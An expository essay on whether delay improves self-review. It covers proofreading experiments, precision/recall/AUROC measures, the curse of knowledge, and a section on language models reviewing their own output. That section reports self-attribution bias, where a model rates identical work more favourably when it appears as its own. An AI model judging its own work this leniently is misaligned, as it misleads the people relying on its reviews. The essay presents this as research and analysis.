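# Reviewing One's Own Work After a Delay: What Distance Does for Human and AI Evaluators

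## What it means to review one's own work from a distance

Writing guides commonly advise people to put finished work aside and check it later with "fresh eyes". The Roman teacher of rhetoric Quintilian, in *Institutio Oratoria* (1920 translation), called this the best method of correction, because after an interval a text seems new and looks like someone else's work. Recommendations differ on how long to wait. West Virginia University's *How to Proofread Your Paper* recommends at least ten minutes, the University of Toronto Mississauga's *Revising and Proofreading* recommends a few hours and ideally a day, and the UNC Writing Center's *Editing and Proofreading* suggests hours, days or weeks. The poet Horace told a young writer to hold his work back until the ninth year, though the reason he gave was that a writer can still delete what he has not published. This range, from ten minutes to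 nine years, suggests that the advice isn't based on measurements of how the benefit grows with time.

The advice combines three claims: that people find more errors later, that their verdicts are more accurate later, and that the passage of time causes the improvement. The first can be true without the second, and the second without the third. A writer who returns in a bad mood and marks every second sentence will probably find more errors, but many of the marks will be wrong. A writer whose verdicts do improve after a week may owe the improvement to a night's sleep, in which case waiting one day would have been enough.

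Self-evaluation is a judgement of a piece of work, or of one's own knowledge, by the person or system that produced it. An author who proofreads a chapter is doing it, and so is a student who guesses how well she knows tomorrow's exam material. Delay is the time between producing work and reviewing it. Since waiting does nothing to the text, it can only help by changing the reviewer. Cognitive distance is the umbrella term for whatever makes a reviewer's state of mind or information differ from the producer's, and delay is one way to get it. The UNC Writing Center suggests others, such as changing the size, spacing or colour of the text so that it looks unfamiliar, or handing the paper to a friend. (With the friend, of course, the review stops being self-evaluation.)

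### What a delay might change

A delay might weaken four things. Familiarity with the text may fade, so the writer has to read the words again and skips fewer errors. Memory of what the writer meant may also fade, which is why a CUNY guide tells students that waiting helps them see what is on the page "and not what you meant to write". Anchoring, the pull of an earlier judgement or answer on a later one, may weaken once the writer has forgotten deciding that a paragraph was fine. Investment, the attachment people have to work because they made it, chose it or put effort into it, may weaken too. Quintilian expected this, and compared the attachment to the affection people lavish on a newborn child.

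Which shortcuts could replace a delay depends on whether familiarity or attachment makes writers miss their errors. If it is familiarity, an odd typeface might help as much as a week's wait, and people in proofreading experiments should catch more errors when they check a text days later than when they check it at once. The typeface won't help if the cause is attachment.

A delay also brings rest and new knowledge, which have little to do with distance from the work. West Virginia University gives rest for the brain and eyes as a reason for its ten-minute delay. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, Campbell and Stanley (1963) listed rival explanations that threaten comparisons of people before and after a treatment. "History" covers outside events between the two measurements, "maturation" covers changes within people over time, such as growing tired or hungry, and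 "testing" is the effect of having already taken the test. Suppose a student proofreads an essay on Monday night, then again on Thursday morning, and finds five more errors. By Thursday she has slept, attended a class on punctuation, and already read the essay once. Comparing the two results does not show which of these helped. Campbell and Stanley also warned about changes in the observers or scorers, which are a problem for self-evaluation because the reviewer is the scorer. If her standards drift between Monday and Thursday, the error count changes even though her ability to spot errors has not.

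A sounder design randomly assigns people to review their own work either immediately or later, so nobody gets practice from an earlier review. Both groups also review an unfamiliar text by a stranger. If the later group does better by the same margin on the stranger's text as on their own, rest or new knowledge is enough to explain the gain.

Some errors will remain however long a writer waits before reviewing the work. A writer who believes that "accomodate" is the correct spelling, for example, will miss the mistake in every review. Error correlation is the degree to which two judgements go wrong in the same direction on the same items, and the higher it is, the less a second review adds to the first.

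### Measuring whether a review is reliable

For example, two reviewers might check a text that contains 10 errors. Reviewer A flags 12 passages, and 6 of them are real errors. Reviewer B flags 30, and 8 are real. Recall is the share of the errors that a reviewer finds, which is 60% for A and 80% for B. Precision is the share of the flagged passages that are real errors, which is 50% for A and about 27% for B. B is harsher and finds more errors, but 22 of B's 30 complaints are mistaken.

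F1 combines the two numbers into one. It is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A scores about 0.55 and B scores 0.40. An ordinary average would be simpler but flawed because anyone can get perfect recall by returning everything, as the Stanford NLP Group points out in its account of how to evaluate search engines. The table adds two lazy reviewers to the example, assuming that the text has 200 passages and that each error is in a different passage.

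| Reviewer | Passages flagged | Real errors found | Recall | Precision | F1 | Passages judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 6 | 60% | 50% | 0.55 | 95% |
| B | 30 | 8 | 80% | 27% | 0.40 | 88% |
| Flags everything | 200 | 10 | 100% | 5% | 0.10 | 5% |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined | 0 | 95% |

The ordinary average of recall and precision is 55% for A and 52.5% for the reviewer who flags everything, so they look almost equally good. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so it drops to 0.10 for the reviewer who flags everything. The share of correct verdicts, in the last column, is a poor measure here because most passages in most texts are sound. A reviewer who approves all 200 without reading them gets the same 95% as A.

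One would still prefer B where a missed error costs much more than a false alarm. B leaves two errors in the text and A leaves four. The price of those two extra catches is 16 more false alarms, perhaps a quarter of an hour of checking, which is cheap for a sheet of drug dosages and silly for a note to a colleague. The Stanford NLP Group gives paralegals and intelligence analysts as examples of searchers who put up with low precision for the sake of recall. A weighted version of the measure, which the University of Mannheim's *Evaluation in IR* (2020) sets out for students, can express such a preference:

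F = (β² + 1) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

Setting β to 1 gives F1, and larger values put more weight on recall. At β = 2, the two reviewers score almost the same, with 0.58 for A and 0.57 for B. At β = 3, B is ahead, 0.67 to 0.59. Which reviewer is better therefore depends partly on how much harm each kind of error does, which can't be determined by a formula.

The case for B also depends on somebody checking the flags before acting on them. A writer who rewrites every passage B flags will rewrite 22 sound ones. Quintilian described writers who return to everything they write presuming it is full of faults. He compared them to doctors who cut healthy flesh, and said their work comes out scarred and bloodless.

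### Harsher and more accurate

Many reviewers give scores rather than flags, and scores need a different measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of faulty items that a reviewer catches against the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly rejects, as the pass mark moves from lax to strict. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explains the area, for doctors rating medical scans, as the chance that a randomly chosen diseased patient's scan gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy patient's. For written work, it is the chance that a randomly chosen good item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

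Suppose a writer scores five of her own paragraphs out of ten. The three sound ones get 9, 7 and 6, and the two faulty ones get 7 and 4. Pairing each sound paragraph with each faulty one gives six pairs. The sound paragraph scores higher in four pairs, lower in one (6 against 7) and the same in one (7 against 7). Counting the tie as half, the AUROC is 4.5 divided by 6, or 0.75.

A week later, she rereads her work and takes two points off every paragraph's score. Her average falls from 6.6 to 4.6, and she may well feel that she now sees her work as it is. But the paragraphs still rank in the same order by score, so the AUROC is still 0.75. If she had taken two points off only the faulty paragraphs, her average would have fallen only to 5.8, and the AUROC would have risen to 1.

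Leniency is a general tendency to rate work favourably, and the uniform cut reduced it. Discrimination is how well a reviewer's ratings separate good work from faulty work, whatever the average rating, and only the selective cut improved it. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, make the same distinction for people's confidence in their own answers. They call the overall level of confidence "bias" and the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones "sensitivity", and they warn that researchers often conflate the two. They prefer AUROC to simple correlations between confidence and correctness because, in theory, a general tendency to rate high or low does not affect it. But the same person will usually have a higher AUROC on an easy task than on a hard one, so figures from tasks of different difficulty are hard to compare.

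Leniency still affects which paragraphs get rewritten. If the writer rewrites everything that scores below 6, she misses one of the two faulty paragraphs when she uses her first ratings. After the uniform cut, she catches both but also rewrites two of the three sound ones. That may be worthwhile when missing a fault is worse than rewriting a sound paragraph, but she has become stricter without getting better at seeing faults. If an experiment reports only that people rate their work lower after a delay, readers can't tell which of these changed.

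### How a language model comes to review its own work

People also ask an AI system to check what it has just written. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. According to *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a beginners' lesson from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a model's answers draw on two sources. Some knowledge is in the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, and is the same in every conversation. Anything else it needs must be in the context, the text the model receives when it answers, including the earlier conversation. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the context to a working memory.

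A conversation consists of user turns, which normally hold what a person typed, and assistant turns, which normally hold the model's replies. With each new message, the model receives the earlier conversation again, including its own replies, followed by the new message. So if someone asks for a function that sorts dates, gets one and then asks whether it is correct, the model's context contains the original request and the function, which is marked as the assistant's. Some models also keep the reasoning they wrote before producing the function, while others drop it from later turns.

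Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the text in an assistant turn need not have come from the model. An experimenter can therefore put the same code in either an assistant turn or a user turn to change who appears to have written it.

A fresh session is a new conversation that contains the work to be reviewed but not the conversation that produced it. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) uses a strict definition, in which the new session gets only the finished work and a standard review prompt, with none of the instructions, discussion or reasoning behind the work. Fresh-session experiments compare this with review in the original conversation. Some products, however, insert notes from one conversation at the start of the next, so a conversation that looks new to the user may still contain information from the old one. When a conversation grows too long, the software may also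 replace its earlier part with a summary, so the reviewer has only part of the history. If the same model does the review in a fresh session, its weights are unchanged, so it will still have any false belief it picked up in training.

Two tendencies can distort a model's rating of its own work. Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate the same work more favourably when it appears as the model's own earlier output. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, distinguish three settings in which to look for it: the model rates the work in the same reply that produces it, in a later turn of the same conversation, or in a new context where the work appears in a user turn. Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own text over other text, even when nobody says who wrote it. Self-preference can be justified, as Khullar and colleagues note, since a stronger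 model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Self-attribution bias cannot be justified this way, because the work is identical and only its apparent author changes. A new session removes the label that marks the work as the model's own but leaves the wording unchanged, so a model that favours text in its own style could still favour the work.

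## Familiarity with the text: proofreading at once and after days

Readers spend less time on words they can predict from the context, and they skip common words more often than rare ones, according to *What impacts success in proofreading?*, Mouthaan and Vitello's 2022 literature review for Cambridge University Press & Assessment. This saves effort in ordinary reading but makes proofreading harder, because a proofreader has to catch the word that shouldn't be there.

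The usual argument for waiting is the overfamiliarity hypothesis, which says that people know a text they have just written too well to see what is on the page. A writer who has just finished an essay remembers many of its sentences almost word for word. She can predict nearly everything in it, including words that a stranger couldn't guess, so she looks at the words less closely. Where the page has "form" and she expects "from", she reads "from" and moves on. A few days later she has forgotten the exact wording, so she has to read it from the page again and sees the mistake.

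Each step could fail. People might predict a word and check it anyway, or a glance might be enough to catch a misspelling. How much prediction contributes to missed errors is also unclear. Readers sometimes fail to notice that two words in a sentence have swapped places, and in *Readers do not strongly rely on full-context information*, Huang and Staub (2022) tested whether this happens more often when the correct sentence is more probable. They concluded that readers don't rely heavily on the full context when they mentally repair such sentences, though they may use local statistics about which words tend to go together. This counts somewhat against the hypothesis, because a writer differs from a stranger in knowing the whole text, while anyone who speaks the language knows roughly which words go together. The hypothesis could still hold, since a sentence that someone remembers writing may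 create a much stronger expectation than one that is merely plausible.

A rival account leads from the same facts to the opposite prediction. Recognising words and following an argument both take attention. A writer who already knows the text needs less attention for these tasks and can use the rest to look for errors. If so, she should proofread her own essay better than a stranger's, and she should do it straight away, because she would lose this advantage by waiting.

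### Rereading a familiar passage

The evidence for freed attention comes mainly from the psychologist Betty Ann Levy and her colleagues at McMaster University in Canada. In *Proofreading familiar text*, Levy (1983) found that people working within a time limit caught more spelling errors in familiar passages than in unfamiliar ones. The time limit makes this result hard to interpret, because people who read faster get through more of the passage and come across more of the errors.

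In *Proofreading familiar text*, a sequel to the earlier experiments, Levy and Begin (1984) removed a possible confound and found that people detected errors both faster and more accurately in familiar texts. Processing above the level of single words contributed to this benefit, so it can't be explained entirely by faster scanning or by practice at recognising a passage's particular words. They also found no sign that readers processed either the print or the meaning less thoroughly, and favoured the idea that readers shift spare attention to the search for errors.

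Levy's group then had people read the same text several times. *Processing changes across reading encounters* (1986) reports five experiments. Two used nonword errors, which are misspellings such as "studant" that produce no real word. People read faster each time and still caught these errors. They also got faster when the typescript changed between readings, so they weren't just getting used to the look of the page. The other three experiments used word errors, where a real word stands in the wrong place. Readers can catch these only by noticing that the grammar or the sense is wrong, so a reader who skims and predicts should miss them most often. Familiarity helped people find these errors, and they kept finding them over repeated readings.

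In *Fluent Rereading*, Levy, Di Persio and Hollingshead (1992) used different misspellings on every reading so that people couldn't just remember where the errors were. Over four or five readings, people read faster, and their detection of the new misspellings stayed level or improved. Levy, Nicholls and Kohen got a similar result with schoolchildren, both good and poor readers, who read faster, found more errors and understood the passage better on later readings. The researchers took this as evidence against the theory that fluent readers sample the print and fill in the rest from memory. The overfamiliarity hypothesis assumes something similar about writers.

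These consistent results from a long series of experiments rule out the simple claim that knowing a text makes people bad at checking it. But reading a passage five times is different from writing it. A writer chooses each word, perhaps after rejecting two others, and rereads the sentence several times while working on the next one. Psychologists later compared ways of getting to know a text and found that it felt more familiar to people who had generated it than to those who had studied it in other ways. They suggested that this familiarity could lead proofreaders to see what they expect.

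### Essays on student life

In 1993 two psychologists compared both kinds of familiarity in one experiment. They asked students to spend 30 minutes writing an essay on student life. The essays that students later proofread contained errors such as "The best part of student like is socializing". After a 20-minute interval, each student proofread an essay in one of three conditions, with about 10 students in each:

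- the student's own essay
- another student's essay, after studying an error-free version of it
- another student's essay, with no preview

Students found fewer errors in their own essays than in a stranger's essay they had never seen, as the overfamiliarity hypothesis predicts. But students who had previewed someone else's essay found more errors in it than students who hadn't, as Levy would have expected. Students proofreading their own essays found about 20% fewer errors than those proofreading a familiar essay by someone else, even though they had waited 20 minutes, twice the minimum that West Virginia University recommends.

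In a second experiment with a two-week interval, the authors' disadvantage largely disappeared. The researchers concluded that it probably came from extreme familiarity rather than from anything special about knowledge that people generate themselves. This interpretation is reasonable, although attachment to an essay could also fade in two weeks.

Taken together, the results suggest that some familiarity with a text helps a proofreader, but a great deal of it hurts. If so, a writer who waits would at first get better at finding errors, as her memory of the exact wording faded and left her with a general knowledge of the text. Later she would lose that knowledge too, and after the nine years Horace recommended she would be no better at finding typing errors than someone who had never seen the text. The best wait would fall somewhere in between, but the 1993 experiments tested only two intervals,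 so they don't show how long it is.

They are also weak evidence for the curve itself. With 10 people per group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the groups' true averages are about 1.3 standard deviations apart (the standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average). That is a very large effect in psychology. Smaller differences will usually be missed, and those that reach statistical significance will tend to look bigger than they are, because with so few people only a large observed difference can be significant. The same problem affects the apparent recovery after two weeks. If a second small experiment finds no clear gap, the gap may have closed, or the experiment may have missed it.

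The two intervals were also tested in separate experiments, rather than by randomly assigning authors from one group to review their work either at once or later. The design does include essays by strangers, which help to rule out rest as the explanation.

### An attempt to repeat the result

Burgoyne (2019) returned to the question with an eye tracker in *Automaticity as a Hidden Cost of Expertise*, a doctoral dissertation from Michigan State University. Its proofreading experiments later appeared in a journal article with several co-authors. In the first experiment, students wrote essays, the experimenters added errors, and the students proofread, then proofread again in a second session a week later. The table gives the share of errors they found.

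| Session | Own essay | Someone else's essay | Authors' lead | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First session | 88.6% | 83.3% | +5.3 points | .059 |
| A week later | 84.1% | 87.7% | −3.6 points | .158 |

In the first session the authors did better than the strangers, the opposite of the 1993 result. The p-value was .059, so if authorship made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 6 times in 100. Psychologists conventionally ask for fewer than 5, so the lead is suggestive at most. A week later the authors did worse than the strangers, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 16 times in 100.

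These figures don't support waiting a week to proofread. If a delay cured overfamiliarity, authors should start behind non-authors and then catch up, but here they started ahead and fell behind. The figures don't show that waiting harms proofreading either, because neither gap is statistically significant and the students had already proofread once before the second session.

Burgoyne considered the possibility that the authors were familiar with their essays without being overfamiliar. This would reconcile the result with the hypothesis by putting them near the top of the curve, alongside the 1993 students who had previewed another person's essay. (Burgoyne's first experiment had no such group, so a direct comparison isn't possible.) But almost any result will fit the curve if one can decide afterwards how familiar people were, for example by calling authors moderately familiar if they did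 well and overfamiliar if they did badly.

The second experiment was a fairer test because Burgoyne tried to create overfamiliarity in advance. Writers got extra time to study their own essays, and a memory test checked how much they had retained. This time they did proofread worse than people who were given somebody else's essay, but the difference was small and not statistically significant. The result is in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but its size is disappointing because the extra study should have made the effect easier to find.

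### What the eye movements add

Eye tracking seems ideal for testing this hypothesis, which is partly about where people look. A reader who works from the print should skip fewer words, make more and longer fixations (the short pauses during which the eye takes in text), and go back more often than one who relies on prediction. Burgoyne used such measures and found that students who made more fixations and spent longer on the task caught more errors.

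This supports one step of the argument, that close looking goes with finding errors, but it doesn't show that people look less closely at their own writing. The correlation is across different students, and a conscientious student will probably look longer and find more errors in anybody's essay. To support the whole argument, the recordings would have to show the same people making fewer fixations on their own text than on a stranger's, missing errors in the places they skimmed, and reading more closely again after a delay.

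Eye tracking would still leave some misses unexplained, because people can look straight at an error without noticing it. Burgoyne separates errors that readers overlook from errors that they see but fail to detect. An eye tracker can help with the first kind, but for the second it can show only that the reader looked at the word.

Burgoyne also measured cognitive ability. In the second session, students who scored higher on Letter Sets, a test of finding the rule behind groups of letters, tended to find more errors (r = .45). Differences between proofreaders therefore mattered a good deal, perhaps more than whose essay they were reading. Comparisons between very small groups are less trustworthy for this reason too, since two or three unusually good proofreaders can shift an average.

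### Why the experiments disagree

Burgoyne's sample was probably too small to settle the question either. One of the reported correlations for the second session, .32 with a p-value of .030, implies about 46 participants. If half of them read their own essay and half read another, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, and would often have missed a smaller one. Participants also couldn't gain much from a delay because they already found 85% to 90% of the errors. An experiment with subtler errors might show a benefit that this one couldn't. No larger replication appears to have followed.

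The degree of familiarity may matter too, as the curve implies, and an experiment with single sentences gives this idea some independent support. Before proofreading, participants read, copied, memorised or paraphrased sentences, half of which contained errors. They proofread common words and sentences with easily guessed wording more slowly and less accurately. Having seen a sentence before did not affect their speed. Memorising a sentence had opposite effects on accuracy depending on how predictable its wording was, and the researchers concluded that people who memorise a highly predictable sentence can become more likely to overlook an error in it.

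These experiments cover a narrow set of conditions. A student who wrote for half an hour probably knows only a few of her sentences well. A doctoral student who has revised the same chapter forty times is more likely to be too familiar with the text, but none of the experiments included such writers. The laboratory results could therefore understate the problem for the writers who most need the advice.

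The kind of error also matters. In 2009 psychologists had a computer program insert errors into a passage that each participant had written and into one by another person. The program replaced function words, such as "of" and "the", with other real words, so that a spell checker would be unlikely to catch the errors. Participants had to both identify and correct the errors, and they did better with their own writing. Asking for corrections may have helped people with their own passages, since someone who remembers writing "of" knows at once what should replace "or", while a stranger has to work it out. The researchers, however, attributed the advantage to noticing, because a word that doesn't belong stands out more in a familiar sentence.

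This exposes a problem with all experiments that plant errors. Planting lets the experimenters calculate recall, because they know exactly how many errors there are. But the author wrote a correct sentence that somebody else changed, so her memory of the original can alert her to the change. Her memory may not help with her own mistakes. If she typed "form" for "from", she has probably already read past it several times, and a misspelling like "accomodate" will look right to her if she believes that is how the word is spelled. The 2009 set-up is a good model of checking a draft after a co-author has edited it, but a poor model of checking a draft nobody else has changed.

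So experiments with planted errors probably overestimate how well authors proofread their own work, which makes the deficit in the 1993 experiment more striking, if it is real. Burgoyne's null results also don't exclude a benefit from delay when people look for their own slips. To test this, experimenters would need to leave writers' own errors in the text, have independent editors identify them, and compare how many the writers find immediately and after a week. Such a study would only cover surface errors, not ambiguous claims or missing explanations, which a writer can overlook even when she reads every word correctly, because she doesn't notice that the reader lacks something she knows.

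Most of these results also measure only recall, the share of planted errors that readers found. Without a count of false alarms, they can't show whether an author who finds fewer planted errors is worse at telling errors from correct text or just more lenient towards her own essay. The distinction hardly matters for misspellings, since few people flag correctly spelled words. It matters more for word errors, where a suspicious reader can flag correct phrases.

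### Reading aloud and changing the font

If waiting helps because it makes people read the words again, then anything else that makes them do so should help too, without the wait. Reading aloud is an obvious candidate, because the reader has to say each word and may stumble at a missing "the" that a silent reader can overlook.

The best evidence comes from Cushing and Bodner's *Reading Aloud Improves Proofreading (but Using Sans Forgetica Font Does Not)*. Nebel (2022) describes their second experiment in *When Revising, Read Out Loud*, written for teachers. Participants proofread some passages silently, some aloud and some in Sans Forgetica, a typeface designed to be hard to read. Each passage contained one to five errors of grammar or word choice that ordinary spelling and grammar checkers are likely to miss. Participants found far more errors when they read aloud than in either of the other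 conditions, although they didn't notice that it had helped.

This result is more useful to a writer with a deadline than anything in the research on delay. But the participants were checking passages the experimenters supplied, so it doesn't show that reading aloud works by undoing familiarity. Reading aloud seems to help people proofread in general, but the experiment wasn't designed to test whether it helps authors more than strangers, or as much as a week's wait.

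Reading aloud is unlikely to help much with errors that sound like the right word, such as "bored" for "board". Mouthaan and Vitello describe a 1991 experiment, by the pair who later ran the student-life study, in which students proofreading a 1,100-word text missed more of these errors than errors that sounded different, such as "beard" for "board". Reading an error-free version first didn't remove the problem, and the experimenters suspected that people had read less carefully the second time. Reading aloud is also unlikely to improve a reader's grasp of an argument. In four experiments with passages from reading tests, people who read aloud consistently did better on memory questions, but not on comprehension questions.

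Changing the font is easier still, and the UNC Writing Center recommends changing the look of a text to make it less familiar, but the evidence is much less encouraging. The font Sans Forgetica did not help proofreaders in Cushing and Bodner's experiments. Its designers meant it to help people remember what they read, on the theory that extra effort improves learning, but the preregistered experiments in *Sans Forgetica is not desirable for learning* found no memory benefit either.

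Other fonts have done little better. Mouthaan and Vitello found only limited evidence that typeface affects proofreading, and more consistent evidence that larger characters help, up to a point. In a Swedish experiment they describe, students proofread passages of about 1,020 words in either Times New Roman or Haettenschweiler, a heavy, cramped display face. The students found Haettenschweiler more taxing and had more trouble detecting spelling errors in it. However, background speech made students worse at finding errors of meaning in Times New Roman but not in Haettenschweiler, perhaps because the difficult font forced them to concentrate. Someone proofreading in a noisy office might therefore benefit a little from a hard-to-read typeface, but might also miss more misspellings.

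A new font is probably a poor substitute for forgetting, because it changes the shapes of the letters but leaves the writer's memory of her sentences intact, so she can predict the next word as well as before. In Levy's experiments, people kept their gains in reading speed when the typescript changed. The psychologists who inserted wrong function words in their 2009 study suggested that a substantial change of typescript could even make such errors less noticeable to an author, by weakening the familiarity that made them stand out. Any strangeness also wears off quickly; Mouthaan and Vitello cite experiments in which readers were slower with an unfamiliar font at first but soon reached their usual speed.

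A change in appearance can also make people more critical without making them more accurate. *Proof-reading Monospaced and Proportionally-spaced Typefaces* compared text in typewriter faces, where every letter has the same width, with ordinary typeset text. Proofreading accuracy did not differ significantly, but people raised more false alarms in the typewritten version. Judges in a follow-up test also thought that a text needed more revision when it was typewritten. Typewritten pages look like drafts, and people may look for faults in a draft. A writer who sees many new problems after switching her essay to Courier should check a few of them against the original before rewriting.

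## Knowing what was meant: revising for a reader

A technician fills a tank, closes its valve and reads the pressure gauge. She then leaves a note for the next shift: "Check the pressure after filling the tank with the valve closed." The note is clear to her because she has just done the job and knows the valve should be closed for the pressure check. A colleague could just as easily think the valve should be closed during filling. A month later the technician finds the note and can't remember which she meant.

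The note seemed complete to her on the first day because she filled in from memory what was missing. Better proofreading wouldn't have helped, since she saw every word and each was the one she intended.

People who know something find it hard to imagine not knowing it, so they overestimate how much others will understand. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge. If this is why writers overlook unclear passages, a delay might help by letting them forget what they meant.

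### How often people think others understand them

The best-known demonstration is a guessing game that Elizabeth Newton studied for her 1990 psychology doctorate at Stanford. "Tappers" picked one of 25 well-known songs, such as "Happy Birthday to You", and tapped its rhythm on a table for a listener to identify. They expected listeners to recognise about half the songs. According to The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners*, listeners guessed only three of the 120 songs, or 2.5%.

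Someone tapping out a song hears the tune in her head as she taps. Keysar (2008), in *Egocentric processes in communication and miscommunication*, argues that speakers similarly have their intended meaning in mind as they talk, so their words sound clearer to them than they are. Tapping is an extreme case because a bare rhythm carries very little information. Sentences carry much more, so speakers should overestimate their clarity by less than tappers do.

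In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, Keysar and Henly (2002) tested how well speakers can tell whether they have been understood. In each of 40 pairs, one person read out 16 ambiguous sentences, such as "Angela killed the man with the gun", trying to convey a meaning the experimenters had specified. The listener then chose a meaning, and the speaker guessed whether the listener had understood. Speakers thought they had succeeded 72% of the time, but listeners understood only 61% of the sentences.

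*Illusion of Transparency*, on Read the Sequences, also reports that speakers thought they had been understood in 46% of the cases where listeners misunderstood them, and thought they had not been understood in 12% of the cases where listeners did understand. The approximate counts for every 100 sentences are as follows.

| | Listener understood | Listener misunderstood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
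| Speaker expected success | 54 | 18 | 72 |
| Speaker expected failure | 7 | 21 | 28 |
| Total | 61 | 39 | 100 |

(Reports in the Chicago Maroon and by Schonwlad, in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, use the 46% differently, as the share of expected successes that were really failures. Keysar puts that share at half. Neither fits the other figures, which make it 25%.)

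The speakers overestimated their own clarity, but their judgements were still informative. If each misunderstanding counts as an error to find, they found 21 of 39 (54% recall), and 21 of their 28 suspicions were right (75% precision). The AUROC is about 0.71, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Writers who judge their own clarity similarly would need to suspect more of their sentences, but they would already have some idea of which ones to suspect.

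Warning people doesn't seem to be enough, since the speakers still overestimated their success after the experimenters told them the sentences were ambiguous. Although people might avoid such sentences when choosing their own words, Keysar and Henly thought the bias would be worse in that case, because in ordinary life nobody points out the ambiguity.

A larger, preregistered experiment found a bigger gap. In *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022), 120 pairs of Mandarin speakers tried to convey one of four possible meanings of phrases such as "What have you been up to?" Listeners picked the right meaning 44% of the time, but speakers thought listeners had understood 70% of the time. Speakers' confidence was only weakly related to whether the listener had understood (average correlation .23). Speakers also expected Americans who knew no Chinese to get half the meanings from a recording,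 but the Americans got 35%. Listeners couldn't ask questions, so the results apply more directly to notes and emails than to conversation.

### Knowing the meaning and producing the words

A second experiment by Keysar and Henly complicates the case for forgetting. They told 37 "overhearers" what each speaker was trying to convey, played them recordings of the sentences, and asked which meaning they thought the listener had understood. Although the overhearers knew the intended meaning as well as the speakers did, they expected listeners to understand only 56% of the time, slightly below the true figure.

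The overhearers also knew the meaning but did not make the overestimate, so knowing the meaning does not seem to be enough to cause it. Keysar suggested that speaking takes mental effort, which leaves less for judging the result, and that speakers know which pauses and stresses they put in to help. If so, a writer misjudges her words because she produced them, and she might judge them better later even if she remembered perfectly what she meant.

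However, an earlier experiment by Keysar, which Read the Sequences also describes, found that knowledge alone can mislead people about how a message will be understood, even when they didn't write it. Participants read that Mark ate at a restaurant June had recommended and left her a message calling it "marvelous, just marvelous". Among those told that the meal was bad, 59% thought June would hear the message as sarcastic, compared with 3% of those told that it was delicious.

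The two results are compatible if knowing the meaning hides an ambiguity that nobody has pointed out, and producing the words makes it even harder to see. The overhearers had to choose between possible meanings, so they could hardly miss that there was more than one. A writer rereading her own note isn't given a list of meanings. On the first day she both knows what she meant and has produced the words, and forgetting would deal with only one of these problems.

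Because taking another person's view requires mental effort, a short break might help a writer even before she forgets anything. In another of Keysar's experiments, participants moved objects around a table on instructions from a "director". When the director asked for "the small truck", the participant could also see an even smaller truck that the director could not. Adults looked at this irrelevant truck as quickly as children did, though they were better at correcting themselves before reaching for it. They were much more likely to ignore the director's view when they had to remember five sets of numbers instead of two. A writer in the middle of a paragraph also has a lot to keep in mind, including what comes next. Once she has finished, she has more attention for the reader, so she might review the paragraph better after lunch than in mid-sentence.

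### Children revising their own texts

These experiments concern speech and single messages. Much of the research on revising longer texts has been done with schoolchildren. In 1982 the psychologist Elsa Bartlett reported that children found more faults in other children's texts than in their own. In their own texts, they had particular trouble finding ambiguous references, such as a "he" that could mean either of two boys. This pattern suggests that the children missed faults because they knew what they had meant. A child who knows which boy she is writing about has no reason to notice the ambiguity, but knowing the story does less to hide a missing verb. If attachment to the text were the cause, both faults should have been harder to find.

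In *Children's Revision of Textual Flaws*, pupils from second to fifth grade did not find flaws of meaning especially difficult to detect and revise in text somebody else had written. The experimenters wrote the passages and presented them as submissions to a class newspaper. Planted flaws may be more obvious than natural ones, but the result makes it less likely that Bartlett's children simply lacked the skill. Other research indicates that children who correctly judge how understandable a text is go on to revise it successfully. The difficulty is mostly in noticing that something needs to change, which is the step a delay is supposed to improve.

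There is very little direct evidence that a delay helps writers revise for a reader. *delayed revising* (Kissner, 2010), a teacher's blog post, describes what appears to be a 2001 study by the French psychologist Lucile Chanquoy. Children in third to fifth grade wrote a text and revised it either later the same day or the next day. The delay led to more revision, especially more changes of meaning.

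Counting changes of meaning doesn't show whether a text improved. They are at least the right kind of change, since a child who only corrects spelling won't fix an ambiguous "he". But while changing "he fell in" to "my brother fell in" helps the reader, changing the brother to a cousin is also a change of meaning, and it makes the story no clearer. The next-day group may also have been more rested, or more willing to work on a text they had been tired of the previous afternoon. To find out whether the delay improved the texts, someone would have to give both versions to readers who don't know which is which and test what they understand.

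There is even less evidence for adults. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned adult writers to revise either immediately or days later, and then tested which revisions readers understood better. The advice to wait before revising for clarity therefore rests mainly on an argument about forgetting.

### The argument from forgetting

The argument has four premises:

1. Writers overlook unclear passages because they remember what they meant.
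2. After a delay they no longer remember it.
3. A writer who has forgotten what she meant reads her text as a stranger would.
4. A stranger notices where the text is unclear.

If all four were true, waiting would clearly help. The experiments on speakers and overhearers suggest that remembering is part, but perhaps not all, of the problem.

A writer probably forgets the details of what she meant more easily than the main point. The technician can easily forget which step a phrase in her note referred to, but someone who has spent a year on a thesis won't forget its main claim in a month, and probably never will. So a delay is more likely to expose an ambiguous pronoun than an argument that never states its conclusion, because the author will still supply the conclusion herself.

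The comparison with a stranger is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose the note had said "Fill the tank to the usual level". A new colleague wouldn't know what the usual level is, but the technician will understand the note for as long as she works there, even if she forgets when and why she wrote it, because she still knows the job. Knowledge of a subject generally outlasts memory for the wording of a text by years, so an expert who puts an article aside for a month still has her expertise when she returns to it. She may notice a clumsy sentence but miss that it uses a term her readers have never met.

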